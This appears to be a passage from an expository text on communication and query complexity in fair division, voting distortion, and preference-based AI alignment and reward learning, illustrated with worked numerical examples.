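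Lin and colleagues also show that checking whether a given division is EF1 can take Θ(m) comparisons, even for two people with identical additive valuations. Suppose Ann has 700 items and Ben has 701, all worth nearly the same to both of them. To confirm that the division is not EF1, a checker must establish that Ben's bundle would still be worth more than Ann's whichever one of his items is removed. This takes at least 701 comparisons, one for each of Ben's items, but 13 comparisons are enough to find an EF1 division of the same items.

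The earlier rule that verifying never takes more communication than finding assumes that an oracle chooses both the answer and the evidence. Here the checker must handle any division he is given, including bad ones, without being told which item to remove. A mediator who has found an EF1 division by halving knows the tipping item, and if he names it, Ann can confirm the result with a single comparison between her bundle and Ben's bundle minus that item.

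Under some standards, comparisons alone cannot determine whether a division is fair. A division among n people is proportional up to one item (PROP1) if each person would have at least 1/n of the total value after adding one item from outside her bundle. Suppose three people share four items, three worth $1 each and one worth between $1 and $2. If one person gets nothing, the division can be PROP1 only if the fourth item is worth at least $1.50. But every comparison has the same answer whether that item is worth $1.40 or $1.60.

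Bu and colleagues nevertheless find a PROP1 division with O(n⁴ log m) comparisons. Their method uses a test that accepts only bundles that are PROP1 and rejects only bundles worth less than 1/n of the total. Many bundles are both PROP1 and worth less than 1/n, and the test may accept or reject these, so the method never has to settle the borderline cases.

### Why EFX takes so many more questions

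Oh and colleagues prove that finding an EFX division takes a number of value queries proportional to m, even for two people with identical additive valuations. Since m value queries reveal such a valuation, the mediator can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor compared with learning every item's value.

Feige (2024) proves in *Low communication protocols for fair allocation of indivisible goods* that EFX still takes Ω(m) bits whatever kind of question is asked, even with randomness. To see why, suppose there are 1,402 items. Ann and Ben both value the same 701 items at $1 each and the others at a tenth of a cent each. One of them must get at least 351 of the dollar items. If that person gets any item beyond those 351, removing it leaves at least $351, while the other person has at most $350.70. An EFX division must therefore give one person exactly 351 dollar items and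 nothing else.

A mediator who doesn't know which items are valuable has to pick 351 items, none of them cheap. Any one choice is right for fewer than one in 2³⁵¹ of the possible sets of dollar items, so a deterministic method needs at least 2³⁵¹ possible results, and so at least 351 bits. An EF1 division still takes 13 comparisons. It guarantees the poorer person $350.35, compared with $350.70 under EFX.

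The number of questions becomes exponential for submodular valuations, which have diminishing returns. Plaut and Roughgarden prove this for value queries, again with two people who have identical valuations. In an example with 31 items, a bundle of fewer than 15 is worth $2 per item, a bundle of more than 15 is worth $30, and each bundle of exactly 15 has its own value between $29 and $30.

An EFX division must give one person 15 items and the other 16, because in a more uneven split the larger bundle is still worth $30 after losing an item, while the smaller is worth at most $28. The person with 15 items must also not envy the other person after any one of the 16 items is removed, so her bundle must be worth at least as much as each of the 16 bundles of 15 items that this could leave.

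We can call two bundles of 15 neighbours if they share no item, and call a bundle a local maximum if it is worth at least as much as each of its neighbours. An EFX division corresponds exactly to a local maximum, so a method that finds one with few queries can find the other with few queries too.

Finding a local maximum on this landscape can take a very large number of queries. An adversary can answer each query with a higher value than the last, so the highest point found so far usually has a neighbour that might be higher still. To prevent this, the searcher has to surround a large region with points already queried. But every region of the relevant size has an enormous border, because any two bundles with no item in common are neighbours. For 31 items, Plaut and Roughgarden's lower bound is about 4.7 million value queries. Even randomised methods need exponentially many.

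### The same division in 32 bits

Ann and Ben could find an EFX division of these 31 items with 32 bits of communication. Ann works out, on her own, the split that makes the less valuable bundle worth as much as possible. She breaks ties by putting as many items as possible in that bundle. She announces the split with one bit per item, and Ben uses one more bit to choose a bundle.

Ben cannot envy Ann because he chose his bundle. If Ann still envied Ben after some item was removed from his bundle, she could have moved that item to the other bundle when she made the split. The less valuable bundle would then have been worth more, or worth the same with more items, which contradicts the way she chose the split. Plaut and Roughgarden show that this works for any two valuations with free disposal, even if they differ. Feige points out that when everyone has the same valuation, any one person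 can work out a fair division and announce it in about m log₂ n bits.

The numbers differ because Ann can search her own preferences without sending any bits, while a mediator using value queries has to ask her about one bundle at a time. The exponential number of queries therefore comes from restricting the format of the questions. But the 32-bit method is realistic only if Ann can do the search, and there are more than 300 million ways to choose 15 of the 31 items. If she has to think about each bundle before she knows its value, the 4.7 million queries may be a better guide to the effort required.

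### When fair division takes exponential communication

A mediator might not want to settle for EF1 if a fully envy-free division is available. Plaut and Roughgarden (2020), in *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, study how much communication it takes to find such a division or establish that there isn't one. They also consider weaker versions with a fraction c. Each person's bundle must be worth at least c times anyone else's for the envy standard, or at least c/n of the total for the proportional standard. For two people and deterministic protocols, the results are:

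| Valuations | Envy standard | Proportional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | exponential for every c above 0 | exponential for every c above 0 |
| Subadditive | polynomial up to c = 1/2, exponential above | polynomial up to c = 2/3, exponential above |
| Submodular | polynomial for every fixed c below 1, exponential at 1 | polynomial for every c, including 1 |

In the polynomial protocols, Ann first looks for a split where she would be happy with either side. If she finds one, Ben chooses. If she doesn't, she sends Ben a list of her minimal bundles, which satisfy her but would not if any item were removed. Ben then looks for a division that gives her one of these bundles and also satisfies him. The protocol is short when the list is short. For subadditive valuations and the envy standard with c = 1/2, Ann can fail to find a suitable split only if she values one item more than all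 the others together. Her list then contains just that item.

With randomness, two people can find a fully envy-free division, or learn that none exists, with little communication, even when their valuations are unrestricted. Suppose neither person is indifferent between the two sides of any split. An envy-free division then exists unless they prefer the same side of every split. They can check whether their lists of preferences are identical in a few bits, using the coin-flipping test that Ann and Ben used for films. If the lists differ, they can find a split where they disagree by repeatedly halving the lists, and each takes their preferred side. With 30 items, each list has 536,870,912 entries, but 29 halvings are enough. The test has a small chance of error, and Plaut and Roughgarden note that people may be wary of randomness in a divorce or inheritance.

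With three or more people, the problem takes exponential communication for both standards and every c above 0, even with submodular valuations and randomised protocols. But EF1 takes only polynomial communication for any number of people with unrestricted valuations. An EF1 division always exists, so the mediator never has to prove that there isn't one.

### Choosing a standard

For two people, EF1 and EFX divisions both always exist, but finding an EF1 division takes fewer questions because EF1 allows an error of one item. The mediator can stop once he has narrowed the switch in Ann's preferences down to a single item. EFX may require him to place hundreds of nearly worthless items correctly.

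Feige finds the same contrast among other standards for additive valuations. One combines PROP1 with a guaranteed fraction of each person's maximin share, which is the most she could be sure of getting if she divided the items into n bundles and received the worst one. The fraction is two thirds for two people and falls towards a half as the number of people grows. A randomised protocol meets this standard with O(n log m) bits on average, or about log m per person.

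Guaranteeing the full maximin share can take Ω(m) bits. In the example with 701 dollar items, the maximin share is $350.70, so one person must again get 351 dollar items and nothing else. If the cheap items were worthless, the maximin share would be $350, and any division that split the dollar items 350 to 351 would guarantee it. For valuations in which every item is worth either $1 or nothing, O(n log(m/n)) bits are enough on average. Raising the value of each cheap item from zero to a tenth of a cent can therefore change the number of bits needed from logarithmic to linear in m.

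A mediator limited to comparisons can also essentially match the best known guarantee for dividing chores with full numerical values. *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any fixed number of people, O(log m) comparisons can keep everyone's burden within a factor of 13/11 of their maximin share, plus an arbitrarily small error.

A standard that needs few answers, such as EF1, suits a large collection of small items because the envy it permits is worth at most one item, but it can be a poor choice if one item dominates. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a house and its furniture, and both value the house more than all the furniture combined. Giving Ann the house and half the furniture satisfies EF1, because Ben would not envy her if the house were removed from her share. If Ann keeps the house, EFX would require Ben to get all the furniture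 he values. A mediator who expects a few dominant items can ask about them separately, then use a method that needs few answers for the rest.

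## How much must each person say when one decision is made for everyone?

A committee choosing a policy, or a company training one AI model for all its users, has to give everyone the same thing, whereas a mediator dividing goods can give each person something different. Suppose 100 colleagues are choosing one dish for a party. Fifty-one rank pizza first, curry second and sushi third, and the other 49 rank curry first, pizza second and sushi third. Pizza would win under most voting rules, because a majority prefers it to either alternative.

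These rankings hide how strongly people feel. Suppose each person has 100 points, which she divides among the dishes in proportion to their value to her:

| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 51 who prefer pizza | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| Each of the 49 who prefer curry | 2 | 97 | 1 |
| Total for the group | 1,883 | 6,436 | 1,681 |

Curry is worth 3.4 times as much to the group as pizza. But if the pizza lovers instead gave pizza 97 points and the curry lovers gave curry only 35, everyone would submit the same ranking as before, and pizza would be worth 3.6 times as much as curry. Someone who sees only the rankings can't tell these cases apart, so either dish might be a poor choice. In both cases, flipping a coin between pizza and curry gets about 64% of the best total on average.

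The distortion of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the total welfare of the option chosen. If the rule involves chance, the ratio uses the average welfare of its choices. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1, and the party example shows that any rule that picks a single dish from rankings has a distortion of at least 3.4. Giving everyone the same budget of points is a standard assumption. Without a limit of this kind, how much one person values an option could outweigh everyone else's preferences, and no deterministic rule would have a finite distortion.

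*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case for any set of rankings, each person divides her points equally among her top few options and gives the rest nothing. The table is close to this pattern, since the pizza lovers hardly distinguish between the three dishes and the curry lovers care about only one.

### How many bits common voting rules need

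*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) works out how much people must communicate to find the winner under 11 voting rules. Plurality, which elects the option with the most first choices, needs the least. With 1,000 options, each person can name her favourite in 10 bits.

Under the single transferable vote, the option with the fewest supporters drops out in each round and its supporters move to their next favourite. People don't need to submit full rankings in advance, because only the supporters of the eliminated option have to name a new favourite. When k options remain, those supporters make up at most 1/k of the voters. With 1,000 options, each person names at most about 7.5 favourites on average, which takes about 75 bits.

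With m options, the Borda rule gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on. Each person must communicate on the order of m log m bits, about as many as a full ranking, which takes 8,530 bits for 1,000 options. Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds hold even when an oracle knows everyone's ranking and only has to prove who won. Their upper and lower bounds match for all but two of the rules, one of which is the single transferable vote.

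These figures measure how much people must communicate to apply a particular rule, not whether the winner is a good choice. A group that cares about total welfare can design the question and the counting method together.

### Bits against welfare

In 2019, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues asked in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* how low distortion can go if each person may send only a given number of bits. A ballot can have any format, and one with 1,024 possible answers counts as 10 bits.

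Rankings are an inefficient format. In a proposed alternative, each person names her t favourite options and puts each of them into one of a few value bands. With 1,000 options, naming 100 favourites takes about 464 bits, and sorting them into 11 bands takes another 346. The table compares this format with others, ignoring constant factors in the distortion.

| What each person reports | Bits | How the group chooses | Distortion for 1,000 options |
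|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | at random | 1,000 |
| Her favourite | 10 | most votes | 1,000,000 |
| Full ranking | 8,530 | best deterministic rule | 1,000,000 |
| Full ranking | 8,530 | best randomised rule | 32 |
| 100 favourites with rough values | 810 | highest estimated total | 10 |

Plurality does so badly because an option can win with barely a thousandth of the votes, from people who give it a thousandth of their points. Everyone else might give nearly half their points to another option that hardly anyone puts first.

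A year later, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, found the best possible trade-off up to logarithmic factors. Guaranteeing distortion d with m options requires each person to send about m/d bits if the ballot format is fixed, and about m/d³ bits if the organiser may choose the format at random. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, that is about 100 bits with a fixed format and about one bit with a random one.

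The lower bound for fixed formats comes from disjointness, which is the problem of the two friends and the films, extended to more people. Suppose there are somewhat more than d people, and each divides her points equally among a private set of options. The sets are all the same size, just large enough to cover all m options if they don't overlap. Either no two sets overlap, or a sizeable fraction of the people share some option. In the second case, the shared option is worth so much more than the others that a rule with distortion d must have some chance of choosing an option that at least two people want. The group could therefore use the rule to find out whether the sets overlap. Finding this out takes at least m bits in total, or about m/d from each person.

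In the randomised method, each person compresses her values into a short list of randomly weighted sums. The organiser adds up everyone's lists to get a compressed version of the group's totals. He uses this to draw options with probability proportional to the square of their total value. He makes about 4m/d³ draws, which is four in this case, and chooses the drawn option with the highest estimated total. Squaring makes an option likely to be drawn if it is far better than the rest, and if many options are about equally good, most draws will be acceptable.

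The figures of 100 bits and one bit leave out logarithmic factors, which matter at this size. The proven bound for the randomised method includes a factor of log³ m, which is nearly 1,000 for 1,000 options. The bounds therefore show that random formats need far fewer bits when m and d are large, but they don't show a reduction here. The bit count also leaves out the work of valuing all 1,000 options, which people would have to do before they could compute the sums.

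Both lower bounds assume that everyone fills in the same kind of ballot and that each person's values fully determine her answer. Without these assumptions, very short answers can be enough. At the party, each person could write down one dish at random, with probabilities equal to her points. A typical pizza lover would vote for pizza 35% of the time and for curry 33%. On average, curry would get 64 votes, pizza 19 and sushi 17, in exact proportion to the totals in the table. As the number of voters grows, the distortion of this method approaches 1, although each person sends less than two bits. But people would have to randomise honestly according to the strength of their feelings, which is a lot to ask in an election.

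### Adding a few values to rankings

A questioner who already has everyone's rankings can also ask for a few numerical values. Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis (2026), in *The Distortion of Stable Matching*, study how much this helps in matching n women with n men. The rankings may allow many stable matchings. One is best for all the women and another is best for all the men. Either could have arbitrarily more total value than the other, and which one does can't be determined from the rankings, so deterministic methods that use only rankings have unbounded distortion.

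One value query per person brings the distortion down to 2. Each woman reports her value for her partner in the stable matching that is best for the women, and each man reports his value for his partner in the one that is best for the men. The questioner adds up each side's reports and chooses the matching with the larger sum. No stable matching can give either side more than the sum it reported, so the best total is at most the two sums combined. The chosen matching is worth at least the larger sum, which is at least half of that.

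Guaranteeing more than half of the best total takes many more questions. In the hard case, only one woman and one man value anything. Each of them values all partners equally down to some hidden point in their ranking, and the rest at zero. The questioner has to find both points by repeated halving, so each person must answer on the order of log n adaptive questions, or n if the questions are fixed in advance. Getting within a fraction ε of the best total takes Θ(log(1 + nε)/ε) questions per person. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, getting within 10% takes about 67 questions each, ignoring constants, while getting half of the best total takes one.

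### Finding an option that everyone accepts

High total welfare can leave some people with very little, so a group might instead insist on a choice that everyone accepts. As described earlier, Choo and colleagues study a planner who proposes lotteries and hears only "accept" or "reject". In one of their examples there are three people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum she accepts |
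|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Beth | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three people. But a lottery that picks option 1 with probability 25%, option 2 with 60% and option 3 with 15% is worth 0.64 to Ann, 0.725 to Beth and 0.32 to Cleo, so they all accept it.

The deterministic method proposes a lottery and asks people in turn whether they accept it, until someone rejects it. It then learns that person's acceptance rule in full and proposes a new lottery that satisfies every rule learned so far. If no such lottery exists, the planner has proved that the menu of options has to change.

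A planner who needs unanimity has to question nearly everyone, but one who wants high average welfare can question a random sample, because one unusual person hardly changes the average. A planner who can guess who will be hardest to satisfy can ask those people first and may need fewer questions. If the guesses are wrong, the planner has to ask more questions but still gets a correct answer.

If no lottery suits everyone, the planner might want the one that the most people accept. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all cases. This is true even if the planner already knows everyone's values and minimums, so asking more questions would not remove the difficulty.

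### What structure buys

The bounds for voting allow a person's values for different options to be unrelated, apart from their fixed total. If the values are related, a few bits can convey much more. A common assumption is that people and options are points on a map, like homes and possible sites for a hospital, and that everyone wants the chosen site to be close. Distortion is then the ratio of total distances. If Ann and Ben both live near one site, any other site near one of them is also fairly near the other, so we can learn something about a person's neighbours from her answer.

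*Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2020) gives a randomised rule that asks only for first choices and has a distortion of 3 − 2/m, which is below 3 for any number of sites. No rule that uses only first choices can guarantee a lower distortion. Deterministic rules that get b bits from each person have a distortion at least on the order of m/b.

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) studies a questioner who instead puts pairs of options to a majority vote. It shows that m − 1 votes are enough for a distortion of O(log m). With any fewer, the distortion is unbounded, because some group of options is never compared with the others and could be much closer to everyone or much further away.

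Another assumption suits AI systems better, because a language model can produce far too many answers to list. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) describe each option by k known features, such as how formal or detailed an answer is. Each person has a weight for each feature and values an option at the weighted sum of its features. Features and weights are non-negative, each option's features add up to 1, and so do each person's weights.

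The distortion then depends on k and not on the number of options. The best achievable distortion is on the order of √k for randomised rules and between k² and k³ for deterministic ones. One deterministic rule shortlists the strongest option in each feature and takes a plurality vote on the shortlist. With ten features, each person names one of at most ten options, which takes under four bits, even if there are a million options to begin with.

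The proof assumes that the options are varied enough to reflect everyone's weights. Each person's largest weight is then at least 1/k, and some shortlisted option scores at least 1/k on that feature. Her favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/k² to her. The winner gets at least 1/k of the votes, so its total is at least n/k³, compared with a maximum of n. For ten features, this guarantees only a thousandth of the best total. The independence from m is valuable, but the guarantee is weak unless k is very small.

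*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gets a much stronger result by choosing the comparisons carefully. Each comparison corresponds to a direction in the space of features, such as "more formal and slightly shorter", and the questioner asks each person about one random direction. If he could ask Ann about every direction, she would say yes to half of them. The average of those directions would point exactly along her weights, because the parts pointing to either side would cancel. Similarly, averaging over many people who each answer once gives the average person's weights.

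Since values are weighted sums, the average weights determine the average value of every option. One bit per person is therefore enough to find the option with the highest welfare, if enough people answer. The number needed is polynomial in k and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The result requires that the questioner can construct a comparison in any direction, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size.

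One comparison per person doesn't reveal how people disagree. Suppose half of them want formal answers and the other half want informal ones just as strongly. Every comparison then splits the population 50–50, as it would if they disagreed about length instead. A neutral tone would avoid making one half much happier than the other, but the data don't show that people disagree about tone. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, because each person's pair of answers shows which tastes go together. The developer has to know that both answers came from the same person, and preference datasets usually don't record this. Asking each person one question about whether they strongly prefer one answer to another is also enough, for almost every definition of "strongly".

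### Training one AI model for everyone

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion to language models without assuming that values depend on known features. A model can give m possible answers to a prompt, and each user values each answer between 0 and 1. Developers show random pairs of answers to many users, typically one pair each. Every user follows her own Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability

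1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is her valuation and β measures how consistently people choose the better answer. If someone picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, and the numbers below use this value. Because choices are partly random, they carry some information about how strongly people feel, as the random votes at the party did.

Standard reward learning fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from one person. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Since every answer faces the same random mix of rivals, these rewards rank answers by their share of wins, which is a version of the Borda score. A model trained only to maximise reward would therefore always give the Borda winner.

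Gölz and colleagues define distortion in the limit of unlimited comparisons, and for some methods they also bound the extra loss from having only finitely many. To see why some loss remains even in the limit, suppose 18.7% of users value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer's average value is then 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others.

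The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it affects choices less than ten times as much. A gap of 1 moves the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 99%, while a gap of 0.1 already moves it to 61.3%. As a result, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and the data would look the same whichever answer was special. If there are many answers, no method can do much better than guessing, so every method gets less than half of the best average value. Making the majority's preference still weaker, and the minority smaller to match, raises the distortion to 2.34. For large β, this lower bound is about β/2.

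The bound covers every method if each user makes one comparison. If users make more, it might not hold for a method that uses the links between a user's comparisons. But it still applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer in a majority vote, including standard reward learning.

### How Nash learning compares

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, searches without a reward function for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the model could produce. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly 2.34, which matches the lower bound.

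The proof compares the Nash mix with the mix with the highest welfare. When β is 4.6, each unit of the Nash mix's average value raises its win rate by at most 1.149, and each unit of the other mix's average value lowers it by at least 0.49. Since the Nash mix wins at least half the time, 1.149 times its average value must be at least 0.49 times the other mix's. The other mix's average value is therefore at most 1.149/0.49 = 2.34 times the Nash mix's.

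In practice, developers don't let a model move too far from its original behaviour. This constraint makes no difference to the Nash guarantee, but it can greatly increase the distortion of standard reward learning. Suppose there are three answers, and users value them as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

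Suppose also that almost every comparison includes C. C nearly always wins, but B beats it 4.9% of the time and A only 4.6%, because B's few supporters choose B so reliably. B therefore gets a higher reward than A. This would be harmless if the model could learn to give C. But if the original model almost never gives C, the constraint leaves only A and B, and standard reward learning picks B, which is worth about a fifth as much as A. Nash learning compares A and B directly and picks A, which users prefer 70% of the time.

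| Worst-case distortion, β ≈ 4.6, unlimited comparisons | Standard reward learning | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model free to change | between 3.1 and 5.5 | 2.34 |
| Model kept close to its original behaviour | above 5, and exponential in β as β grows | 2.34 |

The distortion of standard reward learning under the constraint can be unbounded if developers choose the two answers in a pair together rather than independently. The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on AI systems and shows new and highly ranked systems more often. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard reward learning can do when the compared answers come from the original model.

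Developers usually penalize changes to the model instead of setting a fixed limit on them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Nash learning keeps its guarantee with a penalty if we compare the resulting model only with models that have changed no more than it has.

The lower bound of 2.34 depends on how little each user says. If a user compared the same pairs repeatedly, and her choices varied as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, developers could estimate from the frequencies how much more she values one answer than another. With such data from enough users, they could find the answer with the highest average value and bring the distortion down to 1. Single comparisons from more users can't do this, because in the hard example each one is no more informative than a coin flip.

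A result that is good on average can still be bad for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the Nash guarantee covers the population as a whole and doesn't extend to groups within it. Developers could train a separate mix of answers for every combination of group memberships, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each with only a small part of the data.

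## How many human judgments does it take to learn a reward function?

The distortion figures for standard reward learning and Nash learning assume unlimited comparisons. Developers can collect only a limited number, so they need to know how many are enough to fit a usable reward function. The number depends heavily on how noisy people's answers are, and on whether developers want accurate rewards everywhere or just one good way of behaving.

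### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward learning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, people prefer the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the options' rewards. This formula sets the consistency parameter β from the last section to 1, which only fixes the unit of reward. If one answer has a reward of 3 and another has a reward of 2, people prefer the first 73% of the time. If the gap is 5 instead of 1, they prefer it 99.3% of the time.

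Developers use the formula to find the rewards that make the collected choices most likely. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is ln(73/27), or about 1. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward.

### Learning from perfect answers

*Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) begins with a person who never makes a mistake when judging an agent's behaviour. The agent acts for H steps, and at each step it is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. The reward function gives a number to each combination of state, action and step. A history lists the state and action at every step, and its value is the sum of its rewards. In each query, the learner shows the person two histories and asks which is better. The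 learner tries to find a reward function that correctly predicts her preference between any two histories.

A household robot with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, for example, has 40 state–action pairs at each step, so its reward function has 200 numbers. When a person compares two histories that differ only at the third step, her answer shows which of two pairs she prefers there. To predict her answers to all comparisons that differ at a single step, the learner must know her ranking of the 40 pairs at every step. Learning the reward function is therefore at least as hard as sorting five separate lists of 40 options.

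A learner that has to fix its questions in advance must compare every two state-action pairs at each step, for the same reason that a fixed list for ranking ten options needs all 45 comparisons. That takes H·SA(SA − 1)/2 queries, or 5 × 780 = 3,900 for the robot. An adaptive learner can skip many of these but still needs Ω(H·SA·log(SA)) queries. For the robot, there are (40!)⁵ combinations of rankings, and log₂ of that number is about 795.8, so the adaptive learner needs at least 796 queries.

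These bounds count only the questions needed to learn the person's order within each step. She may also have to weigh a better second step against a worse fourth one, and learning how she does so can take more questions.

Leaving out even one necessary question can cause a very large error. Suppose two pairs, X and Y, are neighbours in the human's ranking, and the learner never asks the human to compare them. One reward function gives X nearly the maximum reward and Y almost none, another does the reverse, and both fit every answer the learner has. Choosing the wrong one gives an error nearly as large as the whole range of rewards. This is the worst case, and reversing X and Y does little harm if the human barely cares about the difference. But the human gives the same answer whether the preference is slight or enormous, so the learner can't tell from the order how much a mistake would matter.

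The count also assumes that the value of a history is a sum of rewards for its steps. This assumption fails for someone who doesn't mind a robot entering the bedroom, or filming, but strongly objects if it enters the bedroom and then films. If value can depend in any way on the whole history, each of the (SA)^H histories has to appear in some query. The robot has 102,400,000 histories, and each query shows two of them, so the learner needs at least 51,200,000 queries. The steps play the same role as the items in an auction with unrestricted valuations. Drago and colleagues suggest fitting a sum of rewards anyway and accepting some loss.

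| What the robot's learner receives | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect answers, questions fixed in advance | at least 3,900 |
| Perfect answers, adaptive questions | at least 796 |
| The exact probability of each choice | 195 |
| Perfect answers, value depends on the whole history | at least 51,200,000 |

The count in the third row is lower because a probability contains more information than a choice. If the person could report that she would choose X over Y 73% of the time, the learner would know the gap between X and Y is 1. At each step, a chain of 39 such gaps connects all 40 pairs, so five steps take 195 queries. Nobody can report such probabilities exactly, but a learner can estimate them from many noisy answers.

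### What noise does to the count

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single answer gives little information about which of two similar options is better. The table shows how many bits one answer provides if both options were equally likely to be better beforehand, and how many independent answers it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

| Reward gap | Better option wins | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
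|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.000018 | about 108,000 |

For small gaps, a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many answers to detect. Almost all the questions needed to learn a perfect ranking would therefore be about near-ties.

Drago and colleagues nevertheless find that questions about nearly tied options are the most useful, because their learner must also estimate how large the gaps are. If the person chooses X 99.99% of the time, a tiny error in that percentage changes the estimated gap a lot, while the same error near 50% hardly changes it. Measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers if the options are nearly tied, 15,000 if the gap is 5, and 2.2 million if it is 10.

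The learner can measure a large gap with fewer questions by comparing options in between. If three intermediate options divide a gap of 10 into four gaps of 2.5, about 23,000 answers give the same accuracy as 2.2 million direct comparisons. Drago and colleagues' method looks for a chain like this at each step, preferring comparisons whose answers split almost evenly. It recovers every reward to within ε using on the order of S⁴A⁴H/(ε²V²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) along the best chain, where p is the chance that the first option in a comparison wins, so V is at most 1/4.

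They suspect that the advantage of close calls comes from a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. The model infers the size of a preference entirely from how often the person contradicts herself, so its estimates will be wrong if her inconsistency has other causes.

### A lower bound from information

Reward learning researchers also often assume that values are weighted sums of known features. With d features, the number of comparisons needed depends on d and on the permitted error ε. We can derive a lower bound by comparing the information the learner needs with the information each answer provides.

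Suppose each feature's weight is +ε or −ε, chosen by a separate coin flip. Each query shows two answers that differ by one unit in a single feature, so their rewards always differ by ε. A learner that estimates a weight with an error smaller than ε can also determine its sign. If it does this for 90% of the weights, it gets 90% of the signs right.

With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of signs. Any list the learner writes down is at least 90% correct for fewer than 2⁴⁷ of them, so the learner needs about 53 bits of information. But each answer is almost a coin flip and provides at most ε²/(8 ln 2) bits, or about 0.18ε². If ε is 0.1, that is the 0.0018 bits in the table, so the learner needs more than 29,000 comparisons. In general, learning d features takes about 2.9d/ε² comparisons, so doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons, and halving the permitted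 error quadruples it. Choosing the features adaptively does not help, because every question provides equally little information.

Queries that change several features at once can provide more information. Other proofs therefore allow any fixed list of comparisons and measure the error on the same pairs that people compared. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) cites the standard result that the average squared error in this setting is Θ(d/N) after N comparisons, so reducing it to ε² again takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons.

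They also prove that the error falls to Θ(k log(d/k)/N) if only k of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, identifying them takes about 111 bits, and the learner then has 10 weights to estimate instead of 10,000.

The gain on real data was much smaller. Yao and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets with a penalty that favours using few features. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.4% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 67.3% on the other. They tried a range of penalty strengths, including zero, and reported the one with the highest accuracy, so the reported accuracy could not have been lower than the accuracy without a penalty. These results are weak evidence that human preferences depend on only a few of a language model's features.

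### Choosing the questions

A learner that asks about random pairs may waste most of its questions. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, gives an example in which only one possible question reveals anything about a certain feature. If there are 1,000 possible questions, random choice picks that one about once in 1,000 tries. The paper instead uses experimental design, a branch of statistics, to decide in advance how often to ask each question so as to minimize the largest prediction error.

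The resulting plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, though the learner repeats each of them many times. For ten features, the limit is 55 different questions, even if there are millions to choose from. When people instead give each option a noisy score, the bound on the chance of putting two options in the wrong order shrinks like e^(−gap²·N/4d) after N questions. Here too, the closest pairs need the most answers, and the number needed grows with the number of features.

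Adaptive learners can do better by concentrating on options that still look promising. Researchers study this setting as preference bandits, in which a learner repeatedly shows someone two options and tries to show good ones while still learning. The usual measure is regret, the total shortfall of the options shown relative to the best one. If regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

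Many earlier regret bounds also contained a factor κ, which measures how uninformative the most lopsided comparison is. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) note that κ exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5, for the same reason that a gap of 10 took so many comparisons to measure directly. In their method's regret bound, κ appears only in a term that matters less as T grows, because the learner mostly compares good options with similar rewards as it improves. They conclude that learning from comparisons is about as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

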